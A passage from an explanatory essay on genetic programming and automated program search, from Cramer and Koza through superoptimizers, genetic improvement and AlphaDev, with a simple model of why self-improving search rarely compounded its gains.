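# Genetic programming and automated algorithm discovery: what it achieved and why its gains rarely compounded

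## How a program can search for other programs

Genetic programming is a method in which a computer produces a program by trial and selection. A person supplies a way of scoring candidate programs. The computer keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, and makes new ones by changing and recombining those that scored better. It repeats this until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. The method belongs to evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that borrow inheritance and selection from biology. According to McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, it differs from the rest of that family because its candidates are executable, and the computer runs each one to score it.

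People have built systems of this kind since the 1950s, along with related systems that search using heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success). Some of these systems found circuits and algorithms that experts valued. Hardly any used their gains to make further gains faster, even though it seems that a program that improves programs should be able to improve itself. To explain why this mostly didn't happen, we need to describe fairly exactly how such a search works.

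### One run, step by step

Suppose the aim is a formula that fits some data, and the data happen to come from x² + x + 1. The computer has no access to that formula. It has only five sample points: at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 the right answers are 1, 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 3. (The example adapts one that Genetic Programming Inc. published in 2003, *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, which scores candidates by the area between two curves instead of at five points.)

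Before the run starts, a person chooses the ingredients, which here are the variable x, some numerical constants, and the four operations of arithmetic. Each candidate program is a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. For example, x + 1 is a plus sign with x and 1 beneath it. A special rule makes division by zero return 1, so that no tree can crash the run.

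These ingredients and the tree form make up the representation, which determines the search space, the set of all programs the search could in principle produce. This space grows very quickly as trees get deeper. With the four operations and only two possible tips, x and 1, there are 18 trees up to one operation deep, 1,298 up to two, 6.7 million up to three, and about 180 trillion up to four. Many of these trees compute the same thing, but there are soon too many to try one by one.

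The run in this example begins with four random trees, though real runs use thousands or millions. The fitness function, which scores each candidate, adds up how far its output is from the right answer at each of the five points, so a lower score is better. For instance, the program x + 1 returns 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and misses by 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1.

| Random program | Total error |
|---|---|
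| x + 1 | 2.5 |
| x² + 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| x | 7.5 |

None of these programs is any good, but some are less bad than others, which is all selection needs. A common way to pick parents is the tournament, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and takes the best one. Better programs become parents more often, but poor ones still have some chance, which is useful because a poor program can contain a good part.

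New candidates come from variation operators. Mutation cuts off a randomly chosen piece of one program and grows a random piece in its place. If it cuts the constant 2 out of the third program and happens to grow x ÷ x, the result equals 1 everywhere (including at zero, thanks to the special rule), and the error falls from 4.5 to 3.0. Crossover works on two parents. It picks a cutting point in each and moves the piece below one cut into the place of the other. Say the computer picks the two best programs, takes the whole of x + 1 from the first, and puts it where the second has the first x of x × x:

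```
Parent A        Parent B           Child

   +               +                 +
  / \             / \               / \
 x   1           *   1             *   1
                / \               / \
               x   x             +   x
                                / \
                               x   1

error 2.5       error 3.0        error 0
```

The child computes (x + 1) × x + 1, which is x² + x + 1. The remaining parts form a second child, which is just x and has an error of 7.5, worse than either parent. So a single crossover can produce both a perfect program and a useless one. Parent A has three possible cutting points and parent B has five, and four of the fifteen possible pairs yield a perfect child. In trees with hundreds of nodes, the odds are much lower.

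*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* describes success after one generation as contrived and untypical. Usually, the new programs replace the old ones, and scoring, selection and variation begin again. Crossover typically produces about 90 percent of each generation, copying about 8 percent and mutation about 1 percent. Practitioners usually stop after ten to fifty generations because most progress comes early.

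### What people build in beforehand

In that example a person chose arithmetic as the language and distance from the right answer as the score, and both choices suited the problem. One of the earliest experiments shows how much a search can depend on these choices. Nichael Cramer, then at Texas Instruments, tried to evolve a program that multiplies two numbers, and described the attempt in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985). His language had instructions only to set a variable to zero, add one to it, copy one variable into another, run two statements in sequence, and repeat a statement as many times as the value of some variable. Multiplication in this language takes only one loop inside another, with "add one" in the inner loop.

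Cramer first wrote the programs as flat lists of whole numbers, three to a statement. Almost any list of numbers decodes into a valid program, so a randomly changed program usually still runs. But a single mutation at the top of a long program, turning "run these two statements" into "copy this variable", could destroy everything useful below it, and useful code that shifted one place to the right took on an entirely different meaning. So he rewrote the language as trees, confined mutation to the outer branches, and had crossover exchange whole subtrees. The trees can express much the same programs as the lists, but small changes affect them very differently.

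The scoring rule also needed care. A random program almost never multiplies, so a rule that credits only correct multiplication gives nearly every candidate the same score, and selection can't favor the more promising ones. After much experimenting, Cramer settled on partial credit. A program received a little credit for changing any variable, more if an output depended on an input, still more if an input was a factor of the output, and the most if it produced the correct product. Using populations of fifty and stopping at the thirtieth generation, he found that runs with partial credit produced multiplication programs 72 percent more often than control runs without it.

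Cramer reported the ratio but not the number of runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is easy to believe. He also admitted that multiplication was hard to avoid in this language, since even the control runs found it. A person had therefore chosen a language in which multiplication was easy to find, then written a score that guided the search toward it. This raises the question of how to divide the credit between the person and the search, which recurs with almost every later system.

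### From Turing to Koza

The idea of using a program to search for other programs is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists three routes to machine intelligence that Alan Turing named in 1948: a search driven by logic, a "cultural" search through accumulated knowledge, and an evolutionary search with survival value as the criterion. Turing's evolutionary search involved neither a population nor sexual recombination, and in his 1950 version the experimenter's judgement replaced natural selection. An early working attempt came from Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM and published *A Learning Machine* the next year. His system ran random programs of 64 instructions on tiny tasks, such as combining two bits, and at each position in the program favored the instruction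 most often associated with success. It solved some of the tasks but took about a thousand times longer than blind guessing would have, probably because instructions work in groups and scoring each one separately reveals little. Friedberg acknowledged how early this work was, comparing himself in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* to whoever first noticed paper clinging to a comb, with radio still to be discovered.

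Lawrence Fogel got further. He began evolving finite-state machines in 1960, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a short biography on the engineering-history site ETHW. These are simple devices that read one symbol at a time and respond according to which of a few internal states they are in. He mutated a machine, set parent and offspring to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and kept the better predictor. McDermott and O'Reilly think this was probably the first successful genetic programming. John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* formalized a search that used a whole population and recombined its members, typically strings of bits. Cramer's trees came ten years later, and in 1992 John Koza, who had studied under Holland, published the book that founded the modern field. McDermott and O'Reilly count subtree crossover among Koza's key innovations, which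 seems generous, since Cramer's paper already defines crossover as an exchange of subtrees between two parents. The breadth of Koza's work was certainly new. His group had used one method on 81 assorted problems, and he argued in the book that nearly every problem in artificial intelligence can be treated as a search for a program. He kept mutation to a minimum in these experiments to show that the method was not just random search.

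### Better solutions and better searchers

The run above found a better solution to one problem, reducing the best error from 2.5 to zero, but it did not improve the search procedure. Given a new set of points, the procedure would start again from random trees and search in the same way. Readers of this literature can easily mistake a better solution for a better search procedure.

A method can also deliver better solutions over many years without itself improving. By 2010 Koza could list 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria for a "human-competitive" result, such as matching a patented invention. People did improve the techniques along the way, but Koza also observed that the number of results and their intricacy had risen broadly in step with available computing power. An unchanged method would also have produced a growing list as machines got faster.

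A better searcher finds more with the same outside effort (people, hardware and running time). In *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, Fogel and Fogel (1986) evolved finite-state machines to predict a repeating pattern of twelve ones and zeros. Thirty early runs produced no perfect predictors. The two researchers then made the search more effective by setting the chance of adding a state to 30 percent and the chance of deleting one to 10 percent, and ten runs produced five perfect predictors.

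Self-application means using the search to make that sort of adjustment to itself. The idea is old; McDermott and O'Reilly mention an early system by Jürgen Schmidhuber that was mainly about learning how to learn. Self-application doesn't guarantee continued improvement, since a search might make itself 10 percent more productive and then find nothing further to change. How far the gains compound depends on how much each improvement helps to bring about the next.

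A single number can express this. Let S be the productivity of the searcher, for instance the number of useful improvements it finds in a month while people and hardware stay the same. S₀ is its value at the start and Sₙ its value after n rounds of self-improvement. The proportional gain in round n is

gₙ = ln(Sₙ / Sₙ₋₁).

The logarithm is there because proportional gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplying into adding. A rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 20 to 40 are both doublings, and both count as ln 2. The feedback ratio k is the next round's gain divided by this round's, with no change in outside effort:

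k = gₙ₊₁ / gₙ.

If k stays the same from round to round, the gains run g₁, kg₁, k²g₁ and so on, and their total is g₁(1 + k + k² + …). When k is below 1, that total approaches g₁/(1 − k), so productivity levels off at S₀e^(g₁/(1 − k)). When k is 1, every round brings the same percentage gain, and productivity grows exponentially. When k is above 1, each percentage gain is larger than the last, and growth accelerates. The table shows what happens to a searcher whose first round makes it 10 percent more productive.

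| Feedback ratio k | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | stops at 1.21 times |
| 0.9 | 1.29 times | 1.86 times | 2.49 times | stops at 2.59 times |
| 1.0 | 1.33 times | 2.59 times | 17.4 times | steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 1.37 times | 4.57 times | 6.4 million times | accelerating growth |

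Compounding here means that gains keep producing later gains without more outside effort, which requires a feedback ratio of at least 1. The table shows why this ratio is hard to judge from a short record. After three rounds, a searcher that will never triple its starting productivity has reached 1.29 times that level, and one headed for explosive growth has reached 1.37 times, a difference that ordinary measurement noise could hide.

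Real ratios also vary from round to round. The ceiling holds as long as k never rises above some fixed value below 1. If k keeps getting closer to 1, the total can grow without limit, although the percentage gains keep shrinking. Outside effort is a more practical concern, because a laboratory that doubles its hardware every round may measure steady gains even when the true feedback ratio is well below 1. The result also depends on how productivity is measured, since the same history can show shrinking gains on one measure and steady gains on another.

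The simplest reason to expect a ratio below 1 is that easy improvements are found first. Fogel and Fogel saw something like this within a single search. As their machines grew, a smaller share of the possible mutations helped, and evolution slowed down. They observed this in solutions, and the programs that search for solutions may not follow the same curve, but it would be surprising if improvements to those programs didn't also become harder to find.

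There are five competing explanations for why gains so rarely compounded, or why they may do so now. The simplest is that computers were too slow, and that more computing power would bring more and better results, as Koza predicted. A second is that representation was the limit. The evidence for this is that Douglas Lenat's discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, did well for as long as their language suited their subject. A third is that a random edit to a working program seldom improves it and often breaks it. A fourth is that a fixed goal was the limit, because a search that accepts only higher scores discards the odd intermediate designs that lead to something new. The most recent explanation is that large language models, used as variation operators, have removed the old limits by proposing changes that draw on what people already know about programming.

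## What searches found before language models

All five explanations assume that program search found things people wanted. The best-known tally of its successes is Koza's list of 76 human-competitive results. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) examined the 42 winners of an annual prize for such results from 2004 to 2013 and counted how many met each of the list's eight criteria. The prize covers all of evolutionary computation, and 22 of the winners used genetic programming.

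| Criterion | Winners that met it |
|---|---|
| A. Matches or improves on a patented invention, or would merit a new patent | 10 |
| B. Equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new | 20 |
| C. Equals or beats an entry in an archive that recognized experts maintain | 8 |
| D. Deserves publication as new science, even ignoring that a machine produced it | 29 |
| E. Equals or beats the latest human answer to an old problem on which people had made steady progress | 25 |
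| F. Equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it | 25 |
| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| H. Holds its own against people, or against programs people wrote, in a regulated contest | 9 |

Some of these criteria are easier to meet than the name "human-competitive" suggests. Under B and F, a search can qualify by reaching a result that people reached long ago. Of Koza's 76 results, 31 involve patents, and in 29 of those the search reproduced what an existing patent already did. The other two were patentable new inventions, both concerning controllers, the devices that hold a machine to a set speed or temperature.

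Koza also compiled the list himself, his own group produced at least 28 of the entries, and failed attempts are left out. The entries range from quantum circuits and lenses to soccer-playing programs, so the list is good evidence that genetic programming can work on many kinds of problems, but it gives little indication of how often such a search succeeds.

### From one capacitor to Campbell's ladder

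A low-pass filter is a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues set out to evolve one that passed frequencies below 1,000 hertz and blocked those above 2,000. They allowed only capacitors, which let rapid changes in a signal through, and inductors, which resist them.

Circuits contain loops, so they don't fit the tree form that crossover needs. The group therefore evolved trees of instructions for building a circuit. Every circuit began as the same fragment, with a signal source, a load and two plain wires. The instructions could turn a wire into a capacitor or an inductor, duplicate a component in series or in parallel, or connect a point to ground. Arithmetic expressions in the tree set the size of each component.

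To score a candidate, the computer built the circuit and ran it through SPICE, a 217,000-line circuit simulator, to calculate the voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 hertz. The ideal output was 1 volt up to 1,000 hertz and zero from 2,000 hertz, and the five frequencies in between didn't count. The score was the sum of the errors, with any error beyond a small tolerance multiplied by ten. At 100 hertz, for example, an output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the score, while 0.90 volts added 1. Most of the random circuits were too nonsensical for SPICE to simulate, and these received a penalty of 100 million.

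The population of 640,000 circuits was spread over 64 processors. The best random circuit in Koza's example had one capacitor, running from the signal line to ground. He thinks such simple beginnings are typical. A random circuit with several working parts will almost never have them all in the right places with matching values, but a single capacitor filters a little, which is enough for selection to build on.

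In generation 32, after roughly 21 million candidates, a run produced a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor in line with the signal. It met the requirements at all 101 frequencies, with a total error of less than 0.008 volts. George Campbell had patented this ladder in 1917. Other runs produced other designs that engineers already knew, including the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s.

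Koza and colleagues tried six kinds of circuit and got a satisfactory one of each on the first or second attempt. One was a controller for steering a robot to a target as fast as possible. Over 72 targets it took a total of 1.541 hours, against a known optimum of 1.518. Some of its routes first veered away from the target, which the quickest route sometimes requires. Another circuit was a high-pass filter, which blocks low frequencies instead of high ones. The group changed only the score, and in generation 27 a run produced a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped, as engineers build it.

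These two filters show how general the method was, but also how little one run helped the next. An engineer who had just designed the low-pass ladder could get a high-pass one by swapping the parts and adjusting their values. The computer started the high-pass run from random circuits again and needed nearly as many generations as before.

### Why so few designs infringed

Koza notes that the evolved ladder infringes Campbell's patent, but such infringement turned out to be unusual. His group took six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000, and evolved a design to do the job of each. Only two of the twelve designs infringed the original patents, which were for a tunable filter (Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb, 2001) and a telescope eyepiece (Albert Konig, 1940). Some of the other ten used the inventor's principle in an arrangement that the patent's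 wording didn't cover, and the rest didn't resemble the original at all.

Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions and a patent describes one of them. A performance score gives no advantage to the one a person happened to think of. The inventor may also have considered factors that the score leaves out.

Twelve cases are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but the explanation is convincing. It also suggests a weakness in the evolved designs. If an inventor chose a layout because it was cheap to manufacture, and the fitness function didn't include cost, the evolved alternative could be more expensive to make without scoring any lower.

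People can also make novelty part of the goal. *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine* (the paper on reinventing Campbell's filter) points out that a useful design sometimes has to lack the key features of every known one, and presents genetic programming as a way to find such designs.

### An antenna that flew

NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on March 22, 2006, carried an evolved antenna. The representation resembled the way a draftsman might draw an antenna. According to Koza, its key instruction adds a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle, and a series of them makes a bent wire that standard software can simulate.

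*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how designers used two evolutionary algorithms, with different representations and different ways of scoring designs, and built the best antenna from each. When the mission's requirements changed during testing for flight, the designers had the advantage of being able to rerun the design process, even that late in the project. They made small changes to the algorithms and evolved new antennas, one of which went into orbit.

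### Short formulas for small algebras

Pure mathematics supplied one of the cleaner successes. A finite algebra is a small set of elements with one or more operations for combining them. Spector, Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic Programming for Finite Algebras*, studied six algebras, each with a single operation. One of them has the elements 0, 1 and 2, which combine like this:

```
0 * 0 = 2     0 * 1 = 1     0 * 2 = 2
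1 * 0 = 1     1 * 1 = 0     1 * 2 = 0
2 * 0 = 0     2 * 1 = 0     2 * 2 = 1
```

A term is an expression built from the operation, such as (x * y) * z. Algebraists look for terms that compute certain functions, because they can learn a lot about a whole family of related algebras from the existence of such a term. One of these functions, the discriminator, takes three inputs, x, y and z, and returns x if x and y differ, or z if they are the same. A theorem guaranteed that these algebras had discriminator terms but gave no practical way to construct them.

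A function of three inputs on a three-element set has 27 possible combinations of inputs, and a candidate's score was its total error over all of them. There are 3²⁷ such functions, or about 7.6 trillion, and only one is the discriminator. Blind guessing is therefore a poor strategy, but the score gave partial credit, as Cramer's did for multiplication.

Mathematicians already had two main ways of finding such terms. Trying every term from the smallest up gives the shortest answer but can take an astronomical amount of time. A recursive construction is quick but often yields terms with millions of operations. Spector and colleagues evolved discriminators for all five of their three-element algebras, and two other kinds of special term for a four-element algebra. One of the terms they printed for the four-element algebra uses the operation 39 times.

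They concluded that genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude "in either time or size". It was much faster than exhaustive search, and its terms were much shorter than the constructed ones, but it didn't beat both methods on both counts. It was still the first practical way to get terms of usable length. This result did lead to further results, but through a person. Kannappan and colleagues add that the work led to new mathematical theory, which David Clark, the mathematician on the team, published in 2013.

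### The shortest machine code

Compilers translate programs into machine instructions using general rules, which can miss better sequences. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that does the same thing as the original code. The search is exhaustive rather than evolutionary, but like genetic programming, it aims to find a program that no one has written.

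One test was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A standard compiler produced nine instructions, and clever programmers could manage with six. The search found four. They rely on the carry flag, a single bit that records the overflow from the last piece of arithmetic:

1. Doubling x pushes its sign into the carry flag.
2. Subtracting a second register from itself, and then subtracting the carry, leaves −1 there if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
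3. Negating the doubled x, with the carry from the previous step, sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
4. Doubling the second register and adding the carry gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

To make the search feasible, Massalin ran each candidate on a few chosen numbers and rejected it at the first wrong answer. This let the program check 50,000 candidates a second, up from about 40 with a full logical check. The program also skipped any sequence containing a piece that a shorter piece could replace. Passing the tests didn't prove that a sequence was correct, so Massalin inspected the survivors by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one.

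Searching for sequences of 12 instructions took several hours, which was about the practical limit. At 50,000 candidates a second, the search could test around a billion candidates in that time, equivalent to between five and six choices for each instruction. On that estimate, each additional instruction would make the search five or six times longer.

Some results of this kind ended up in a widely used compiler. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, Granlund and Kenner (1992) described a superoptimizer that they believed was faster than Massalin's. They used it to search for ways to compare numbers on IBM's RS/6000 processor without a conditional jump, which can delay the instructions after it. It found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16 kinds of comparison, although some of the processor's architects had believed that no such sequence existed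 for many of them. They then added the patterns to the compiler, which could use them in any program it compiled for that processor.

STOKE, a later superoptimizer from Stanford, gave up on trying everything. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, made random changes to a piece of code and gave each version a cost. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes that cost as a weighted sum:

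cost = wₑ × (how wrong the outputs are) + wₚ × (how slow the code is).

STOKE measures how wrong a candidate program is by counting the bits in its output that differ from the right output on a set of test inputs. If the right answer is 8 (1000 in binary), then 9 (1001) is wrong by one bit, but 7 (0111) is wrong by four. This measure is crude, but it gives partial credit and is quick to compute. A formal equivalence check gives only a yes or a no and could process fewer than 100 candidates a second, so Schkufza and colleagues saved it for the most promising ones.

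STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and sometimes accepts one that raises it. Under the usual rule, it accepts a rise of Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With β at 1, a change that adds 1 to the cost has a 37 percent chance of acceptance, and one that adds 5 has less than a 1 percent chance. Accepting some increases lets the search pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.

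The main example was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. From 116 lines of unoptimized code, STOKE produced a version that ran 1.6 times faster than the GCC compiler's fully optimized output and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. GCC's code performed four 64-bit multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE's used a single hardware instruction for the whole product. The new routine was 11 instructions long, no longer than Massalin's programs, but STOKE drew on a large part of the nearly 400 types of instruction available, while Massalin had needed to restrict the search to between 10 and 15. Schkufza and colleagues observe that no series of short local replacements would have turned GCC's version into this one. STOKE handled only code without loops, which rules out most whole programs.

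### Improving software that already works

Genetic improvement starts from a working program and evolves patches, which are lists of edits to its source code. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (a 2022 paper on program synthesis) divides the aims into better function, such as removing a bug, and better performance, such as running faster or using less energy. The search starts close to its goal because people have already written nearly all of the program.

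William Langdon and Mark Harman achieved the most famous speed-up, on Bowtie2, a program that finds where short pieces of DNA belong in the human genome. They evolved a patch that changed seven lines. One edit replaced a loop's condition with zero, so the loop no longer ran. On new data of the kind they had tuned it for, the patched program ran more than 70 times faster on average and found very slightly better matches.

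In *Which is faster*, Langdon (2013) then tried the same patch on a cancer institute's data, where each piece of DNA comes as a pair of sequences, one from each end. He ran a million pairs through each program.

| Program | Processor time (seconds) | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| BWA, the institute's usual tool | 2,140 | 83.1% |
| Bowtie2 | 630 | 82.9% |
| Bowtie2 with the evolved patch | 500 | 82.1% |
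| Bowtie, the older version | 490 | 77.2% |

The gain over ordinary Bowtie2 was now 26 percent. Langdon explains that paired data needs extra code to combine the two ends, and the search had never optimized that code. He would normally advise rerunning the optimization for each new use. The 70-fold speed-up was real but specific to one kind of data, a condition that later mentions tend to omit. *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, for example, gives the figure without it. A 26 percent gain from seven lines is still a good result on data the search wasn't tuned for.

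Researchers have applied the method to many other programs. *Genetic Improvement of Routing Protocols for Delay Tolerant Networks* (2021) mentions work to speed up OpenCV, an image-processing library, and MiniSAT, a solver for logic problems, and to make basic functions such as square roots and logarithms more accurate. Automated program repair, a closely related method, evolves patches to fix bugs.

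### Evolution and reinforcement learning after 2020

By 2020 researchers had begun to apply program search to machine learning itself. That year, Google's AutoML-Zero used evolution to search for complete learning algorithms made of elementary mathematical operations, scoring each candidate by its accuracy on small image-classification tasks. Starting from empty programs, it rediscovered a small neural network trained by gradient descent, along with several known refinements. As with Campbell's ladder, the result was impressive mainly because nobody had built the design into the search, and practitioners already had better algorithms.

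Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, was more useful. It is an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. It also came from an evolutionary search, which started from an optimizer people already used, and the researchers simplified the winning program by hand. For each weight, Lion keeps a running average of the direction in which the weight should move. It uses only the sign of that average, so every weight shifts by the same amount. Adam, the standard optimizer, stores two running averages per weight, so Lion needs less memory. Lion did well on a range of large models but didn't replace Adam and its variants as the usual choice.

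DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries sequences of moves and learns from rewards which moves tend to work well. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 for two four-by-four matrices. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It also reduced the count for five-by-five matrices in that arithmetic from 98 to 96, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95. For four-by-four matrices of ordinary or complex numbers, 49 remained the lowest known count until 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a language-model system, found a method that needs 48.

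AlphaDev searched for short sorting routines in machine code, much as a superoptimizer does. Its routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions instead of 18. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines, which were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists but less than 2 percent faster on very long ones. The programmer Cassio Neri soon published a three-item routine that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

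### Why one result seldom helped with the next

From Massalin to AlphaDev, these searches depended on an exact or nearly exact score that a computer could calculate quickly. This made it practical to test 50,000 instruction sequences a second or 21 million circuits in a run. The searches also needed a representation in which a good answer was small, such as four instructions, seven changed lines or a term with 39 operations. The result was nearly always a finished product, such as a filter or an antenna, which was useful to the people who wanted it but didn't help a computer find another one.

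Faster machine code is different because the search is itself a program and could run on the improved code, but the benefit is tiny. Suppose better compiler patterns made a superoptimizer like Massalin's run 10 percent faster. If each extra instruction makes the search take five or six times as long, that speedup would lengthen the programs it can search in the same time by only about a twentieth of an instruction. It would find almost nothing new, so the feedback ratio would be close to zero.

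Reinforcement learning came closer to compounding its gains. AlphaTensor's network learned from its own attempts, so it searched better as training went on. But that skill was specific to matrix multiplication, and DeepMind had to train AlphaDev separately to work on sorting.

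## The view that computing power was the limit

Koza thought genetic programming achieved little in its early years because computers were too slow. His evidence comes mainly from his own group, which used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002 and obtained 28 human-competitive results with them. The last system was 13,900 times faster than the first and produced 12 of the results, while the first produced none.

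The argument is most convincing for single runs. When the group evolved circuits to do the same jobs as circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, a run took about 80 hours on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers. Koza puts that at about 100 petacycles (a petacycle is 10¹⁵ processor clock cycles). The group's first machine, a Texas Instruments workstation, ran 0.00216 petacycles a day, so the same run would have taken about 127 years on it. The cluster could have repeated the workstation's seven years of work in less than five hours.

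The two patentable inventions came from a 28.8-day run on the cluster, roughly nine times as long as usual. One was a set of rules for tuning a standard type of controller, and these rules outperformed the ones engineers commonly used. The other consisted of three controllers of a different type. The same run would have taken over a thousand years on the workstation, so the absence of inventions from the workstation is very weak evidence about the method.

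Koza also pairs each increase in computing power with a new kind of result. The workstation solved toy problems. The second machine produced two human-competitive results unrelated to patents, and the third reproduced many inventions patented in the twentieth century. With the fourth, the group began to evolve the physical layout of circuits as well as their components. The cluster matched the six patents from 2000 and 2001, and its longest run produced the new inventions.

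In 2010 Koza extrapolated from this trend. If computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty. He expected a growing number of results, and more intricate ones.

### What the extra computing bought

Koza gives each machine's daily capacity and years of use, which allow a rough estimate of the computing used per result. The last two columns below assume that every machine ran continuously for the whole period, so they overstate the computing the group used.

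| Machine | Years | Speed (first = 1) | Results | Capacity (petacycles) | Capacity per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments workstation | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 800 | 67 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 22,000 | 1,800 |

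Between the second machine and the last, the capacity per result rose about 160-fold. Computing speed rose 1,500-fold, while output went from two results in three years to about six a year, a ninefold increase. On these figures, each tenfold increase in computing power roughly doubled the number of results per year. (Counting the longer run as a further increase, as Koza does, brings the total to about five orders of magnitude.)

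Koza could fairly reply that the later results were harder, so they should be expected to need more computing power. They probably were harder, but his ranking is a weak measure of difficulty because it is partly based on patent dates. The group also chose its own targets. After matching Campbell's 1917 filter, it had no reason to use the cluster to match it again. The workstation scored zero partly because the group focused on standard test problems early on.

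The methods changed too. *Jaws 30* (Langdon, 2023), a retrospective on thirty years of the field, describes how Koza's group moved from Lisp to the faster language C, gave its programs reusable subroutines, and later let evolution copy and rearrange those subroutines. Koza took the idea of copying them from biology, where one copy of an accidentally duplicated gene can change while the other keeps doing its job. Separating the effect of these improvements from the effect of faster machines would require running the 1990 method on the 2002 cluster, and Koza's table contains no such comparison.

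Koza notes that simulators, such as the one that tested his circuits, used most of the computer time for most results on his list. This partly supports his view, because it explains why slow machines were such a handicap. But a faster way of scoring candidates would have helped as much as a faster chip. Langdon points out that a score only has to be accurate enough to decide whether a candidate becomes a parent, so calculating an exact one is often a waste of time. Because this work depended on simulators, more computing power could help only where people had already built a good one.

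Faster hardware also comes from work outside genetic programming, so a rising rate of results isn't evidence that the gains compounded. Koza may be right that limited computing power made early results scarce, but that wouldn't explain why those results failed to speed up later ones.

### The record after 2010

The annual prize for human-competitive results, known as the Humies, is a rough test of Koza's prediction. The first competition, in 2004, drew 11 entries. SIGEVO, the professional society for evolutionary computation, reports 15 in 2025. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page, which also covers later years, lists 16 for 2024 and nine for 2026.

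At a doubling every 18 months, computing power would have grown about 16,000-fold between 2004 and 2025. If each tenfold increase had kept doubling the output, as it roughly did for Koza's group, there would have been about 200 entries in 2025.

This comparison is crude and could be unfair to Koza for several reasons. Researchers choose whether to enter. In 2026 the organizers replaced the eight criteria with four stricter ones, and reproducing an old patent no longer counts, which may explain the drop that year. Competing with human engineers also gets harder over time, because they have faster computers too. And Koza, whose group had produced more than a third of the results on his own list, left research around 2005 to work on electoral reform. Still, these factors probably don't explain all of such a large shortfall.

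The recent winners are good but not obviously more intricate than earlier ones. The 2023 gold award went to CryptOpt, which searches for faster machine code for cryptography. STOKE did something similar in 2012, although CryptOpt also proves its code correct. The 2026 gold went to AutoNumerics-Zero, which evolves short programs for computing mathematical functions. Some recent entries, including a silver winner in 2025, use language models to write the changes, so the continued results owe something to a new variation operator as well as to faster machines.

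Kannappan and colleagues examined the winners from 2004 to 2013 and were struck by how many had combined evolution with detailed human knowledge of the problem. One bug-fixing system, for instance, built its repairs from working code elsewhere in the same program. They didn't compare computing budgets, so their analysis can't rule out Koza's explanation, but it suggests that hardware wasn't the only source of the later successes.

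In 2010, the year of Koza's prediction, a group of leading researchers in the field wrote that genetic programming still had significant open problems to solve before it could become a trusted mainstream tool. About a decade later, a follow-up paper argued that most of the field's successes hadn't come from automatic programming, which means generating a program from a high-level description of what it should do. Genetic programming had become useful for design and for fitting formulas to data, but had made less progress on generating programs, the goal it was named for.

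Langdon estimates that the computing power available to the field grew about a million-fold in its first thirty years, yet he asks, "Are we evolving small things?" He thinks several attempts to evolve programs with reusable modules never took hold, and he finds relatively little work on evolving loops or recursion. Modules, loops and recursion let human programmers write large programs without solving every part from scratch.

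### A million generations

Langdon also tried the most direct test, letting evolution run far longer than usual. Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which were still adapting after 75,000 generations and 36 years, inspired him. Perhaps researchers who stopped after fifty generations had given up too early.

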